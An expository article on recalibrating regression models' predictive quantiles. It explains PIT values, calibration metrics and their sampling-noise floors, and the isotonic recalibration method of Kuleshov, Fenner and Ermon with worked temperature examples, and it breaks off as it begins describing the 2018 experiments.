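# Recalibrating the predictive quantiles of regression models: the method of Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon and its conformal extensions

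## Predictive distributions and what it means for one to be calibrated

A regression model predicts a number from an input, for instance tomorrow's noon temperature from today's weather readings. Many models output a probability distribution over possible outcomes, so a user can read off how likely a frost is or how high the temperature could plausibly climb. These distributions are often systematically wrong. For example, a model's 90% quantile is the value that should lie above 90% of outcomes, but it may lie above only 70%.

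Recalibration corrects this fault without changing the trained model. It compares the model's predicted probabilities with outcomes not used in training, then uses the comparison to correct the probabilities. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, proposed a simple recalibration method that works on any regression model. Later work connected the method to conformal prediction, a family of statistical techniques whose guarantees hold for any finite sample size.

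### Reading a predictive distribution

Suppose a model predicts tomorrow's noon temperature as normal with mean 20 °C and standard deviation 2 °C. The cumulative distribution function (CDF), F(y), gives the probability that the temperature will be y or lower, so F(20) = 0.5 and F(22) = 0.84. The density is the slope of the CDF. It peaks at 20 °C at about 0.2 per degree, so the forecast puts roughly 20% probability on the one-degree band from 19.5 to 20.5 °C.

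The quantile function inverts the CDF. For a quantile level p between 0 and 1, it returns F⁻¹(p), the smallest y for which F(y) is at least p. The 10% quantile of the temperature forecast is 17.44 and the 90% quantile is 22.56. The interval between them is the central 80% prediction interval, with 10% of the probability on either side. The CDF determines the density, the quantiles and every interval, so it can represent the whole predictive distribution. F_x denotes the CDF that the model outputs at input x, and F_X the one it outputs at a random input X.

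### The PIT value

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a predictive distribution was right. The forecast put only 2.3% probability on a temperature of 16 degrees or lower, but such days should still occur occasionally. Assessing calibration therefore requires many forecasts and a record of where each outcome fell within its own predicted distribution. The probability integral transform (PIT) measures this position. The PIT value is F(y), the predicted CDF evaluated at the observed outcome y, and it puts outcomes on a common scale whatever the location and shape of their forecasts. An outcome of 21 degrees has a PIT value of 0.69, as does an outcome of 7 degrees on a winter day with a forecast mean of 5 and standard deviation of 4, because both are half a standard deviation above their forecast means.

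If the forecast is right, PIT values are uniform between 0 and 1. Let Y have the continuous distribution F. By the definition of the quantile function, F(y) ≥ p exactly when y ≥ F⁻¹(p). So for every p between 0 and 1,

P(F(Y) ≥ p) = P(Y ≥ F⁻¹(p)) = 1 − F(F⁻¹(p)) = 1 − p.

The second step needs continuity because otherwise Y could equal F⁻¹(p) with positive probability, and the third needs it because a CDF with jumps may skip the level p. The PIT value therefore falls below p with probability p, so it is uniform on [0, 1]. If F_x is the true conditional distribution of Y at every input x, the argument holds at each input and so also on average over inputs.

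Even a perfect forecast can have non-uniform PIT values if its CDF is not continuous. If a rainfall forecast puts 60% probability on exactly zero, for example, every dry day has a PIT value of 0.6, and the values pile up there. The usual remedy is to draw a random number between the CDF just below the outcome (here 0) and the CDF at the outcome (here 0.6). Ziegel (2026) points out in *Calibration of probabilistic predictions* that, with this randomisation, a single fixed forecast F has a uniform PIT value if and only if Y has distribution F. When the forecast changes with the input, a uniform PIT value no longer implies that Y follows the forecast distribution given the input.

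Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, trace the transform back at least to Karl Pearson in 1933. They credit Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, with its use as a test of forecasts and with the underlying principle that forecasts should be judged only by the pairs of forecast and outcome, regardless of how the forecasts were produced. Recalibration applies the same principle by treating the model as a black box.

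### Calibration and sharpness

A model is probabilistically calibrated if its PIT values are uniform over the whole population of inputs and outcomes:

P(F_X(Y) ≤ p) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

The plain word "calibrated" will always mean this property. For continuous, strictly increasing CDFs the event F_X(Y) ≤ p is the same as Y ≤ F_X⁻¹(p), so the condition requires 30% of outcomes to fall below their predicted 30% quantiles, and likewise at every other level. Correct coverage of intervals follows by subtraction. For any two levels p₁ < p₂,

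P(F_X⁻¹(p₁) < Y ≤ F_X⁻¹(p₂)) = p₂ − p₁,

and the central 80% interval contains the outcome with probability 0.9 − 0.1.

Correct coverage of central intervals is a weaker property than calibration. For example, suppose outcomes tend to be higher than a model predicts, so that its PIT values have density 2u at the point u. Only 1% of outcomes fall below the 10% quantile and 81% fall below the 90% quantile, so the central 80% interval still covers exactly 80%. Coverage is also correct at every other central level, so checking only central intervals would not reveal the miscalibration. But a flood wall built to the model's 99% quantile would be overtopped about twice as often as planned.

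Calibration alone is also easy to achieve. A forecast that ignores the input and always issues the overall distribution of Y, F(y) = P(Y ≤ y), is calibrated by the three-step argument above, but it is nearly useless. For example, a weather service that issued the distribution of the whole year's temperatures every morning would be calibrated over the year, but its forecast would be the same in January and July.

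Gneiting and colleagues measured the loss in a simulation. Each of 10,000 outcomes came from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean that varied from case to case. An ideal forecaster knew the mean, while a "climatological" forecaster ignored it and always issued the overall distribution, with variance 2. Their 90% intervals had nearly the same coverage, 90.0% for the ideal forecaster and 90.7% for the climatological one, but the ideal forecaster's intervals were 3.29 wide and the climatological forecaster's were 4.65.

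The missing quality is sharpness, meaning how concentrated the predictive distributions are. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, not on the outcomes, and on its own it is as easy to achieve as calibration, since anyone can issue narrow intervals. Gneiting and colleagues proposed combining the two by maximising sharpness subject to calibration.

They also showed a gap in the principle, which is that a calibrated forecast can be sharper than the truth. In their construction, two kinds of day are equally common, and the outcomes are centred on zero with true standard deviations of 1 and 0.25. The forecast for the first kind is an equal mixture of that day's true distribution and the second day's stretched by a factor of two. The forecast for the second kind is the same mixture shrunk by half. The PIT values are uniform overall, but the average predicted variance is 0.39, against a true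 average of 0.53. The forecast is too narrow on the first kind of day and too wide on the second, and the errors cancel in the PIT values. Uniform PIT values are therefore necessary for a good forecast but not sufficient.

### Why trained models are miscalibrated

One cause of miscalibration is assuming the wrong form of distribution. Practitioners often summarise a neural network's uncertainty as a normal distribution with a predicted mean and variance. Kuleshov and colleagues note that the resulting quantiles will be inaccurate if the real outcomes are skewed or heavy-tailed.

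Approximate Bayesian inference is another source of miscalibration. A Bayesian model averages its predictions over all parameter values, weighted by their posterior probability, which is usually impossible to compute exactly. A popular approximation, mean-field variational inference, treats the parameters as independent. *Bend to Mend* (2025) describes its well-known tendency to make posterior variances too small. In *Variational bagging* (2025), the effect on neural network predictions was modest, and 95% intervals covered about 93% of outcomes. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) proves that in Bayesian linear regression the same approximation can make predictions too uncertain, so widening every interval would not always correct the error.

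Overfitting also harms calibration, even when the model has the right form. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, studied linear models trained to predict a single quantile at a level α above one half. With d input variables and n training examples, a fraction of about α − (α − ½)·d/n of new outcomes fall below the learned quantile when d/n is small. With ten examples per variable, about 86% of new outcomes fall below a nominal 90% quantile. With more variables than examples, the model can fit every training point exactly, and then only about half of new outcomes fall below that quantile.

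Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023), in *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, tested neural networks on 57 tabular datasets and rejected calibration on 11 of them. They used a strict threshold to account for the number of tests, so the networks may also be miscalibrated on some of the other 46.

Two studies seem to disagree about how well calibrated time series foundation models are, and much of the disagreement comes from which models they tested. These models are large networks pretrained on many series and applied to new ones without further training. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found five of them better calibrated than older baselines, with observed frequencies mostly within about five percentage points of the quantile levels on average. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026)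 reports widespread miscalibration across 14 models. The model families Chronos-Bolt and TiRex appear in both studies, with calibration errors of about five points in each. Sundial, which only the later study tested, is the worst calibrated of its 14 models, and its 80% interval covers 40% of outcomes.

### Correcting a model after training

Classification had a remedy for the same problem long before regression did. A support vector machine separates two classes with a plane and outputs a margin, which is an input's signed distance from that plane and not a probability. Platt scaling, which John Platt published in 1999, fits an S-shaped curve that converts each margin into the probability of the positive class without changing the classifier.

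Post-hoc recalibration extends this idea to regression. It applies a non-decreasing function R, the recalibration map, to the CDF F of the trained model, or base model, which gives the corrected forecast R(F(y)). Suppose the model from the temperature example always predicts half the true spread, so that outcomes vary around the forecast of 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 4. Then 22.56, which the model labels as the 90% quantile, lies above only 74% of outcomes. Recalibration relabels it as the 74% quantile. The new 90% quantile is 25.13, which the base model had labelled as the 99.5% quantile. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026) points out that such methods need only the model's CDF values, or samples from which to estimate them.

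The analogy with Platt scaling is looser than it appears, because calibration is defined differently for classification and regression. A classifier is calibrated if each forecast probability matches how often the event occurs among the inputs that receive that forecast. For example, it should rain on 80% of the days given an 80% chance of rain. The regression definition averages over all forecasts at once, so it does not guarantee calibration within groups of inputs.

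Fitting R requires outcomes that the base model was not trained on. Pion and Vazquez (2025), in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, give an extreme example of why. A Gaussian process, a Bayesian model of an unknown function, reproduces noise-free training outcomes exactly. Its prediction intervals at those points shrink to the outcome itself, so coverage on the training data is 100% at every level, regardless of coverage on new data. An overfitted neural network has a milder form of the same problem. The modeller therefore holds back a calibration set of n input-outcome pairs from training and uses it only to fit R. Dheur and Ben Taieb reserved 15% of each dataset for this set. When data are scarce, Kuleshov and colleagues suggest rotating the held-out part, as in cross-validation, and averaging the resulting models.

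The calibration set must also resemble future cases. The usual formal condition is exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the random variables is the same in every order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card changes the odds for the next. If the n calibration pairs and the new test pair are exchangeable, and the base model was trained on other data, then their n + 1 PIT values are exchangeable too. Ziegel explains that, given these values but not their order, the test value is equally likely to be any of them. With nine calibration pairs and no ties, it has a one-in-ten chance of being the largest, however bad the base model is.

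Data that drift over time break the condition, which can make recalibration much less effective. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*, recalibration maps fitted on the earliest fifth of the forecasts reduced the average calibration error on later ones by 37%. The reduction was 67% when the calibration cases came from random points in time.

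## Measuring calibration on a finite test set

Calibration is a property of the whole population of inputs and outcomes, but a test set is only a sample. Even with a perfect forecast, a finite number of PIT values will not be spread evenly over [0, 1]. Every measure of miscalibration therefore includes sampling noise as well as the model's true miscalibration, and on a small test set the noise can account for most of the result.

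### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots, for each quantile level p, the share of test points whose PIT value is at most p. If 26 of 100 PIT values are 0.1 or less, the curve passes through the point (0.1, 0.26). A calibrated model's curve follows the diagonal, apart from sampling noise.

An overconfident model predicts distributions that are too narrow, so too many outcomes land in both tails. Its curve lies above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right. The temperature model that predicts half the true spread, for instance, has a curve through (0.1, 0.26), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.74). Underconfidence has the opposite effect. If the same model predicted twice the true spread, its curve would pass through (0.1, 0.005) and (0.9, 0.995). Bias moves the whole curve below the diagonal when outcomes tend to be higher than predicted, because there are too few small PIT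 values, and above it when outcomes tend to be lower.

Dheur and Ben Taieb add 90% consistency bands to their diagrams, which show where a calibrated model's curve would usually lie. The width of such a band follows from the binomial distribution. With N independent test points, the share of a calibrated model's PIT values at or below p has mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/N). At p = 0.5, a 90% band runs from about 0.42 to 0.58 for 100 test points, and from 0.492 to 0.508 for 10,000. A band calculated this way has 90% coverage at each level separately, so a calibrated model's curve will fall outside it at some level more than 10% of the time.

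### Two numerical errors

Researchers who compare many models need a single number. Write p̂ⱼ for the observed share of PIT values at or below the level pⱼ. Kuleshov and colleagues proposed a weighted sum of squared gaps,

cal = Σⱼ wⱼ (pⱼ − p̂ⱼ)²,

and set all the weights to 1 in their experiments. Their calibration plots use the levels 0, 0.1, ..., 1. Because the error is a sum and not an average, it grows with the number of levels. Moving from steps of 0.1 to steps of 0.01 makes it about ten times larger for the same model and the same data.

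The probabilistic calibration error (PCE) avoids this by averaging. Over M levels it is the mean absolute gap,

PCE = (1/M) Σⱼ |pⱼ − p̂ⱼ|.

*Probabilistic Calibration by Design for Neural Network Regression* (Dheur and Ben Taieb, 2024) uses 100 equally spaced levels. A PCE of 0.05 means that the observed shares differ from their quantile levels by five percentage points on average. The worst possible value is about 0.5, when all outcomes lie above all their predicted quantiles or all lie below them.

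Papers call both errors "calibration error", but the two are not interchangeable. A squared-gap error of 0.05, summed over the nine levels 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9, corresponds to a root-mean-square gap of about 7.5 percentage points, since √(0.05/9) ≈ 0.075.

The PCE and the mean squared gap approximate standard distances between probability distributions. Let G(p) be the probability that a PIT value is at most p, so that G(p) = p for a calibrated model. With many levels and unlimited data, the PCE approaches ∫|G(p) − p| dp, the 1-Wasserstein distance between the PIT values and the uniform distribution. This is the average distance the PIT values would have to move to become uniform. The mean squared gap approaches ∫(G(p) − p)² dp, the Cramér–von Mises distance, which gives more weight to a few large gaps than to many small ones. Some studies instead report the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic,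 the largest gap at any level.

### The noise floor

Gaps of either sign increase these errors, so a perfectly calibrated model never scores zero on average. Its expected PCE is easy to work out. At level p, the gap is approximately normal with mean zero and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/N). The mean absolute value of such a variable is √(2/π) ≈ 0.798 times its standard deviation. Averaging over p requires one integral, ∫√(p(1 − p)) dp = π/8 ≈ 0.393, and the result is

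expected PCE ≈ 0.798 × 0.393/√N ≈ 0.313/√N.

That is 0.031 for 100 test points and 0.010 for 1,000. The expected squared-gap error can be calculated without approximation. The expected squared gap at each level p is the variance p(1 − p)/N, and these sum to 1.65/N over the levels 0, 0.1, ..., 1.

A small reported error is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the test set. Kuleshov and colleagues used eight datasets with between 194 and 8,192 examples and kept a quarter of each for testing. A perfectly calibrated model would have an average squared-gap error of 0.034 on the smallest dataset, which has about 48 test points, and 0.0008 on the largest. The errors they report after recalibration range from 0.006 to 0.083. An error of 0.03 would be no evidence of miscalibration on the smallest dataset, but on the largest it would be nearly forty times the average for a calibrated model.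 Single results also vary widely around these averages, because the standard deviation of the squared-gap error for a calibrated model is about 1.5/N, almost as large as its mean.

Repeating the experiment on several random splits of the data, as most studies do, reduces the scatter but does not lower the floor. Each split's error is still computed on N points, so the average of five such errors has the same expected value as a single error.

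The floor is higher still when test points are not independent. Adler and colleagues tested forecasts from every possible starting point in each time series, so six heart-rate recordings yielded 1,800 forecasts. Neighbouring forecasts share many outcomes, so these 1,800 carry much less information than 1,800 independent forecasts would.

### Correcting for noise and testing for calibration

The bias in the squared-gap error can be corrected exactly. At each level, the expected squared gap is the true squared gap plus the sampling variance of p̂ⱼ, and p̂ⱼ(1 − p̂ⱼ)/(N − 1) is an unbiased estimate of that variance. Subtracting this estimate from each squared gap leaves a total that averages zero for a calibrated model. The total on a given test set can be negative, and truncating it at zero would reintroduce some of the bias.

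The PCE has no equally simple correction. Noise adds 0.313/√N to the PCE of a perfect model. It adds hardly anything when the true gaps are much larger than the noise, because upward and downward fluctuations around a large gap cancel out. Subtracting the floor from every model's PCE would therefore understate the miscalibration of badly calibrated models. Reporting the floor next to the PCE is safer.

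A simulation can turn the comparison with the floor into a formal test. The tester draws N uniform random numbers in place of a calibrated model's PIT values, computes their PCE, and repeats this ten thousand times to see how much the PCE varies by chance. The p-value is the share of simulated PCEs at least as large as the observed one. The test assumes only that the test points are independent.

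### Scores that combine calibration and sharpness

All of these errors would be low for the weather service that issues the same calibrated forecast every morning, even though its forecast doesn't vary with the weather conditions. Forecasters therefore also use proper scoring rules. A scoring rule gives each forecast a penalty that depends on the outcome. It is proper if the true distribution minimizes the expected penalty, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher expected penalty.

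The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is −log f(y), where f is the predicted density and y the outcome. It is low when the forecast concentrated its probability near the outcome and very high when the outcome fell where the forecast put almost none. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the predicted CDF with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz.

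Here 1{z ≥ y} equals 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. The CRPS has the same units as the outcome, and it equals the absolute error when the forecast puts all its probability on one value.

The ideal forecaster of Gneiting and colleagues, who knows the mean of each case, and their climatological forecaster, who ignores it, show why such scores respond to calibration and sharpness together. Suppose a third forecaster knows the mean but states a standard deviation of 0.7 when the truth is 1. The expected errors and scores, for an unlimited test set, are:

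| Forecaster | PCE | NLL | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0 | 1.42 | 0.56 |
| Overconfident | 0.056 | 1.58 | 0.58 |
| Climatological | 0 | 1.77 | 0.80 |

The overconfident forecaster's 90% intervals contain only 75% of outcomes, yet it beats the calibrated climatological forecaster on both scores, because predicting the mean accurately improves the scores more than getting the spread right does. A good NLL or CRPS is therefore not evidence of calibration. When Adler and colleagues compared methods on blood glucose data, the classical forecasting model ARIMA had the best weighted quantile loss, a common stand-in for the CRPS, but the PCE did not show that it was the best calibrated.

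The NLL also needs a density, but many models output only quantiles, and a step-function CDF has no density. The CRPS doesn't need one, because it equals twice the average over all levels τ of the pinball loss, the standard penalty for a predicted quantile. When the outcome is above the predicted τ-quantile, this loss is τ times the distance between them. When the outcome is below, it is 1 − τ times the distance.

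Converting quantiles into a density can worsen a model's ranking. In *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression*, Izbicki and Rodrigues (2026) turned 199 quantiles from the model TabICL into a density by interpolation and numerical differentiation. With 20,000 training examples, TabICL had the best average rank of all methods on the CRPS (1.7), but averaged only 4.3 on log-likelihood. They suggest that the underlying forecasts were good but the conversion made the densities rough.

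### Are neural regression models calibrated?

In the 2023 test that rejected calibration on 11 of 57 tabular datasets, Dheur and Ben Taieb trained networks with three hidden layers to output a mixture of three normal distributions, using the NLL as the loss. They averaged the PCE over five random splits of each dataset and compared it with 10,000 simulated averages for a calibrated model. They needed this comparison because the smallest dataset left only about 21 test points per split, so few that even a perfect forecast would have a PCE of about 0.07.

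With 57 tests, some small p-values will occur by chance. Holm's correction accounts for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.01/57, the next smallest with 0.01/56, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

The count of 11 rejections is hard to reconcile with the same paper's statement that most datasets had a p-value of zero. Holm's procedure rejects every hypothesis with a p-value of zero, so there should have been at least 29. If the p-values are right, miscalibration was much more common than the count suggests.

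Some of the rejections may be due more to the data than to the networks. Dheur and Ben Taieb noted in 2024 that in 13 of the 57 datasets, the ten most frequent values account for more than half of the outcomes. One wine-quality dataset, for example, has only seven distinct outcomes. A continuous predictive distribution describes such data poorly. The NLL is also misleading there, since a model can lower it by concentrating density on the few values that recur.

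Newer models appear to be better calibrated. Tabular foundation models are networks pretrained on many prediction tasks, which take the training rows of a new dataset as input and need no further training. *TabReliBench* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on 81 regression datasets. Their median KS statistics were between 0.044 and 0.054, compared with 0.078 to 0.355 for five conventional models, which included boosted trees and a neural network trained from scratch. The KS statistic has a noise floor of about 0.87/√N, and the test sets ranged from roughly 100 to 5,000 points, so a perfectly calibrated model would have scored about 0.09 on the smallest and 0.01 on the largest. Part of the foundation models' measured error is therefore noise. Their lead over the conventional models is more reliable, because all the models were tested on the same points.

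Izbicki and Rodrigues compared foundation models with stronger competitors and reached a less favourable verdict. On 39 datasets, the foundation models were usually best on log-likelihood and CRPS. But with 5,000 or more training examples, the two versions of the foundation model TabPFN fell to between seventh and ninth on average by KS statistic. The best calibrated method was typically a mixture density network, which Zhao and colleagues did not include. It outputs a mixture of normal distributions, much like the networks in the 2023 study. Ranks don't show the size of the errors, so a model in eighth place may still have small ones.

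Calibration also did not always improve with the CRPS when Zhao and colleagues varied how many predictions each foundation model averaged. Averaging 32 predictions instead of one improved the median CRPS of all seven models, but improved the median KS statistic of only three.

For time series, the measured calibration error depends on how the tester groups the forecasts. Adler and colleagues pooled forecasts and found mostly small errors, with no general tendency towards overconfidence or underconfidence. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* argues that pooling forecasts for different distances into the future can hide errors. If a model's 90% quantile lies above 80% of outcomes one hour ahead and above all of them a day ahead, the pooled share is a perfect 90%. Computing the PCE separately for each distance and then averaging can never give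 a smaller result than pooling. But some of the increase is noise, because splitting N independent test points into H equal groups raises the floor by a factor of √H.

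## Learning a recalibration map: the method of Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon

The curve in a reliability diagram shows how a model is miscalibrated and is enough to correct it. The 2018 method of Kuleshov and colleagues estimates this curve from the calibration set and uses it as the recalibration map R, which corrects every quantile level at once.

### Why the correction works

Let R(p) = P(F_X(Y) ≤ p), the probability that a PIT value of the base model is at most p. R is then the CDF of the PIT values, and a reliability diagram would show exactly this curve if the data were unlimited. When R is continuous and strictly increasing, the forecast R(F(y)) is calibrated, because for every p between 0 and 1

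P(R(F_X(Y)) ≤ p) = P(F_X(Y) ≤ R⁻¹(p)) = R(R⁻¹(p)) = p.

The first step applies R⁻¹ to both sides of the inequality, which keeps its direction because R is increasing. The second uses the definition of R at level R⁻¹(p), and the third uses R(R⁻¹(p)) = p. Together, these steps apply the probability integral transform a second time, to the PIT values.

The model from earlier, whose outcomes tend to be higher than predicted, has PIT values with density 2u. Their CDF is R(p) = p², so the recalibrated forecast is F(y)². Its 90% quantile is the base model's quantile at level √0.9, or about 95%. Its 99% quantile is the base model's 99.5% quantile, and a flood wall built to that height would be overtopped 1% of the time, as planned.

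The proof does not depend on how the base model works or how bad it is. It also reduces the problem to learning a function of one variable, even if the model has a million inputs, which is why a few hundred calibration points can be enough.

The continuity condition excludes some models, though. Suppose a forecast is uniform between 18 and 22 degrees every day, but 15% of outcomes are above 22. All of those outcomes have a PIT value of exactly 1, so R jumps from 0.85 to 1 there. No relabelling can produce a 90% quantile above 22 degrees, because recalibration cannot put probability where the base model puts none. Normal forecasts avoid this problem because they give every range of values some probability.

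### The algorithm

In practice R is unknown, and Kuleshov and colleagues estimate it in three steps:

1. For each of the n pairs in the calibration set, compute the PIT value zᵢ.
2. Pair each zᵢ with P̂(zᵢ), the share of the n PIT values that are at most zᵢ.
3. Fit a function R to these n pairs by regression, with zᵢ as the input and P̂(zᵢ) as the target.

For a new input x, the recalibrated forecast is R(F_x(y)). Any regression method could be used for the third step, but Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon recommend isotonic regression because the true R never decreases and isotonic regression assumes nothing else about the shape of R.

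Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing sequence of fitted values that has the smallest sum of squared distances from the targets. A simple procedure computes it by sorting the points by their input and going through the targets from left to right. Whenever a target is smaller than the one before it, the procedure replaces both with their average, and keeps merging backwards until the sequence so far is non-decreasing. For example, the targets 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 become 0, ½, ½, 1, 1.

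This merging makes the technique useful for classifiers. *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) traces its use in recalibration to Zadrozny and Elkan, who applied it in 2002 to support vector machines, naive Bayes models and decision trees. Their targets were raw outcomes, each 0 or 1, which never come sorted by the classifier's score. Merging neighbouring outcomes turns them into averages that one can read as probabilities. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) describes the result as a form of histogram binning in which the data determine the number and width of the bins.

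In the regression algorithm, isotonic regression has nothing to merge because the targets are already in order. Each target is the share of PIT values at or below z, not an outcome, and this share never decreases as z increases. With no ties, the i-th smallest PIT value has the target i/n. Utpala and Rai (2020) pointed out in *Quantile Regularization* that isotonic regression must then pass through every point exactly. It returns the empirical CDF of the PIT values, which only requires sorting n numbers, so Dheur and Ben Taieb compute it directly.

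The isotonic fit and the empirical CDF can still differ between the n observed PIT values, because isotonic regression fixes R only at those points. The empirical CDF is a step function, whereas scikit-learn's *IsotonicRegression*, a standard Python implementation, interpolates linearly between neighbouring points. Within the observed range, and again with no ties, the two differ by at most 1/n, but only the linear interpolation gives the recalibrated forecast a density.

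Utpala and Rai consider the perfect fit a weakness because a curve through every point also reproduces the noise in each one. It does, but the noise is modest. Where the true R is 0.5, the estimate from n independent calibration points has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, which is 5 percentage points for n = 100 and 1.6 for n = 1,000.

The method predates 2018, except for the isotonic regression. Brocklehurst (1995), in *Software Reliability Prediction*, recalibrated predictions of the time until a program's next failure. The thesis joins the steps of the empirical CDF of earlier predictions' PIT values into a curve and uses it to correct the current prediction. Astronomers used the same operation in *Galaxy Tagging* (2018) when estimating galaxies' redshifts, a measure of their distance. They noticed a systematic deviation in the PIT values and replaced each value of each galaxy's predicted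 CDF with the matching value of the overall empirical CDF of the PIT values. Kuleshov and colleagues presented the idea as a general tool for deep learning and as the regression counterpart of Platt scaling.

### A worked example

Suppose the calibration set has nine pairs, with the sorted PIT values

0.01, 0.03, 0.08, 0.20, 0.55, 0.81, 0.93, 0.98, 0.995.

The model is overconfident. Only three of the nine PIT values lie between 0.1 and 0.9, the range that corresponds to its central 80% interval.

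Now let R map the i-th smallest value to i/10. (The algorithm as published uses i/9, and the reason for the change will be clear shortly.) R(0.01) is then 0.1, so the value that the model called its 1% quantile becomes the 10% quantile. For a day with a normal forecast of mean 20 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, the quantiles change as follows:

| Quantile level | Base model's quantile (°C) | Old level that now has this label | Recalibrated quantile (°C) |
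|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17.44 | 1% | 15.35 |
| 20% | 18.32 | 3% | 16.24 |
| 30% | 18.95 | 8% | 17.19 |
| 40% | 19.49 | 20% | 18.32 |
| 50% | 20.00 | 55% | 20.25 |
| 60% | 20.51 | 81% | 21.76 |
| 70% | 21.05 | 93% | 22.95 |
| 80% | 21.68 | 98% | 24.11 |
| 90% | 22.56 | 99.5% | 25.15 |

The 80% interval was 17.44 to 22.56 and is now 15.35 to 25.15, nearly twice as wide. The median rises by a quarter of a degree because the middle PIT value is 0.55 rather than 0.5.

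The method relabels quantile levels rather than multiplying the quantiles or the spread by a factor. The new p-quantile is the old quantile at level R⁻¹(p). In the table, the new 90% quantile is 2.0 times as far from the mean as the old one, but the ratio is 2.4 for the 80% quantile and 1.8 for the 10% quantile. Stretching the forecast around its mean would give the same ratio at every level. It would also leave the median of a normal forecast unchanged, whereas relabeling can move it.

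Both kinds of correction are in common use. The library that accompanies *Uncertainty Toolbox* (2021) bases its recalibration on the 2018 method, and the current documentation of its *recalibration module* also lists a function that searches for a single factor by which to multiply every predicted standard deviation. Fitting this factor takes less data than relabelling because it is only one number. If the model's only fault is that it understates the spread by the same proportion everywhere, scaling is the right correction, and relabelling would give almost the same answer with enough calibration data. Relabelling can also correct bias, skewness and heavy tails, provided they have the same form for every input.

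That proviso matters, because the method applies one map to all inputs. For normal forecasts with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), the new p-quantile is

μ(x) + σ(x) · Φ⁻¹(R⁻¹(p)),

where Φ is the CDF of the standard normal distribution. The last factor does not depend on x. All recalibrated forecasts therefore share one shape, which the base model only shifts and stretches. On a winter day with a forecast mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 4, the nine PIT values above give an 80% interval from −4.3 to 15.3 degrees. It is exactly twice as wide as the interval for the first day, just as it was before recalibration.

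### What happens beyond the largest PIT value

As published, the algorithm maps the i-th smallest PIT value to i/n. The largest of the nine then gets 9/9 = 1, so the recalibrated CDF reaches 1 at 25.15 degrees and gives zero probability to anything hotter. But with exchangeable data, the new PIT value is the largest of the ten on one day in ten. On each of those days, the temperature would be in a range to which the recalibrated forecast gives zero probability, and the negative log-likelihood would be infinite.

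Dividing by n + 1 removes the problem. The nine values divide the range from 0 to 1 into ten gaps, and a new PIT value is equally likely to fall into any of them, so each gap should get a probability of 1/10, including the two at the ends. Dheur and Ben Taieb use this version, joining the points with straight lines that start at (0, 0) and end at (1, 1). In *Modular Conformal Calibration*, Marx, Zhao and colleagues (2022) also interpret the 2018 algorithm this way and prove a finite-sample bound for it that the original paper did not have.

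Running isotonic regression on the published pairs alone causes problems at both ends. Outside the range of the fitted PIT values, scikit-learn returns "not a number" by default. The user can ask for the value at the nearest end instead, but with the nine values above, the recalibrated CDF would then be 1/9 at every temperature below 15.35 degrees, and a proper CDF has to fall to zero. Adding the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) before fitting avoids both problems. Uncertainty Toolbox similarly requires the probabilities passed to its isotonic fit to span the whole range from 0 to 1.

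Even then, the data do not determine the shape of the end pieces. In the example, the straight line from (0.995, 0.9) to (1, 1) puts the new 95% quantile at the old 99.75% quantile, 25.61 degrees, and the new 99% quantile at 26.58 degrees. Both values come from the straight line and the normal distribution's thin tail, and the nine outcomes do not support them. For the 99% quantile to fall within the range of observed PIT values, the calibration set needs at least 99 points, and a reasonably stable estimate needs many more.

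### Models that predict only a number

The algorithm uses the predicted CDF only to map each outcome y to a number that increases with y. Kuleshov and colleagues note that other increasing functions of y also work, so the method can also give a predictive distribution to a model that doesn't produce one, much as Platt scaling gives probabilities to a support vector machine.

The simplest choice is the residual y − μ(x), the outcome minus the model's point prediction. R is then the CDF of the residuals, and the forecast for a new input is R(y − μ(x)). If 10% of the calibration residuals are below −3 and 10% are above 4, a prediction of 20 has the 80% interval from 17 to 24, and a prediction of 5 has the interval from 2 to 9. These forecasts are calibrated, by the same proof as before. But all intervals at a given coverage level have the same width, so the widths don't show which predictions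 are more uncertain.

For that, the model has to supply some measure of its uncertainty. If it predicts a standard deviation σ(x) as well as a mean μ(x), one can use the standardised residual (y − μ(x))/σ(x). Suppose the 10% and 90% quantiles of these residuals on the calibration set are −1.5 and 2. A prediction of 20 with a standard deviation of 2 again gets the interval from 17 to 24, but a prediction of 5 with a standard deviation of 4 gets the interval from −1 to 13.

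For a normal forecast, using standardised residuals is nearly the same as using PIT values. The PIT value is Φ of the standardised residual, and Φ is increasing, so both put the calibration points in the same order. The recalibrated quantiles agree at the observed points and differ only in the interpolation between them.

### The experiments of 2018

Kuleshov and colleagues tested the method mainly on eight small public datasets. They recalibrated two base models, Bayesian linear regression and a neural network with two hidden layers that used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units. If dropout stays on at prediction time, repeated predictions for the same input vary, and their mean and variance define a normal distribution as the forecast.

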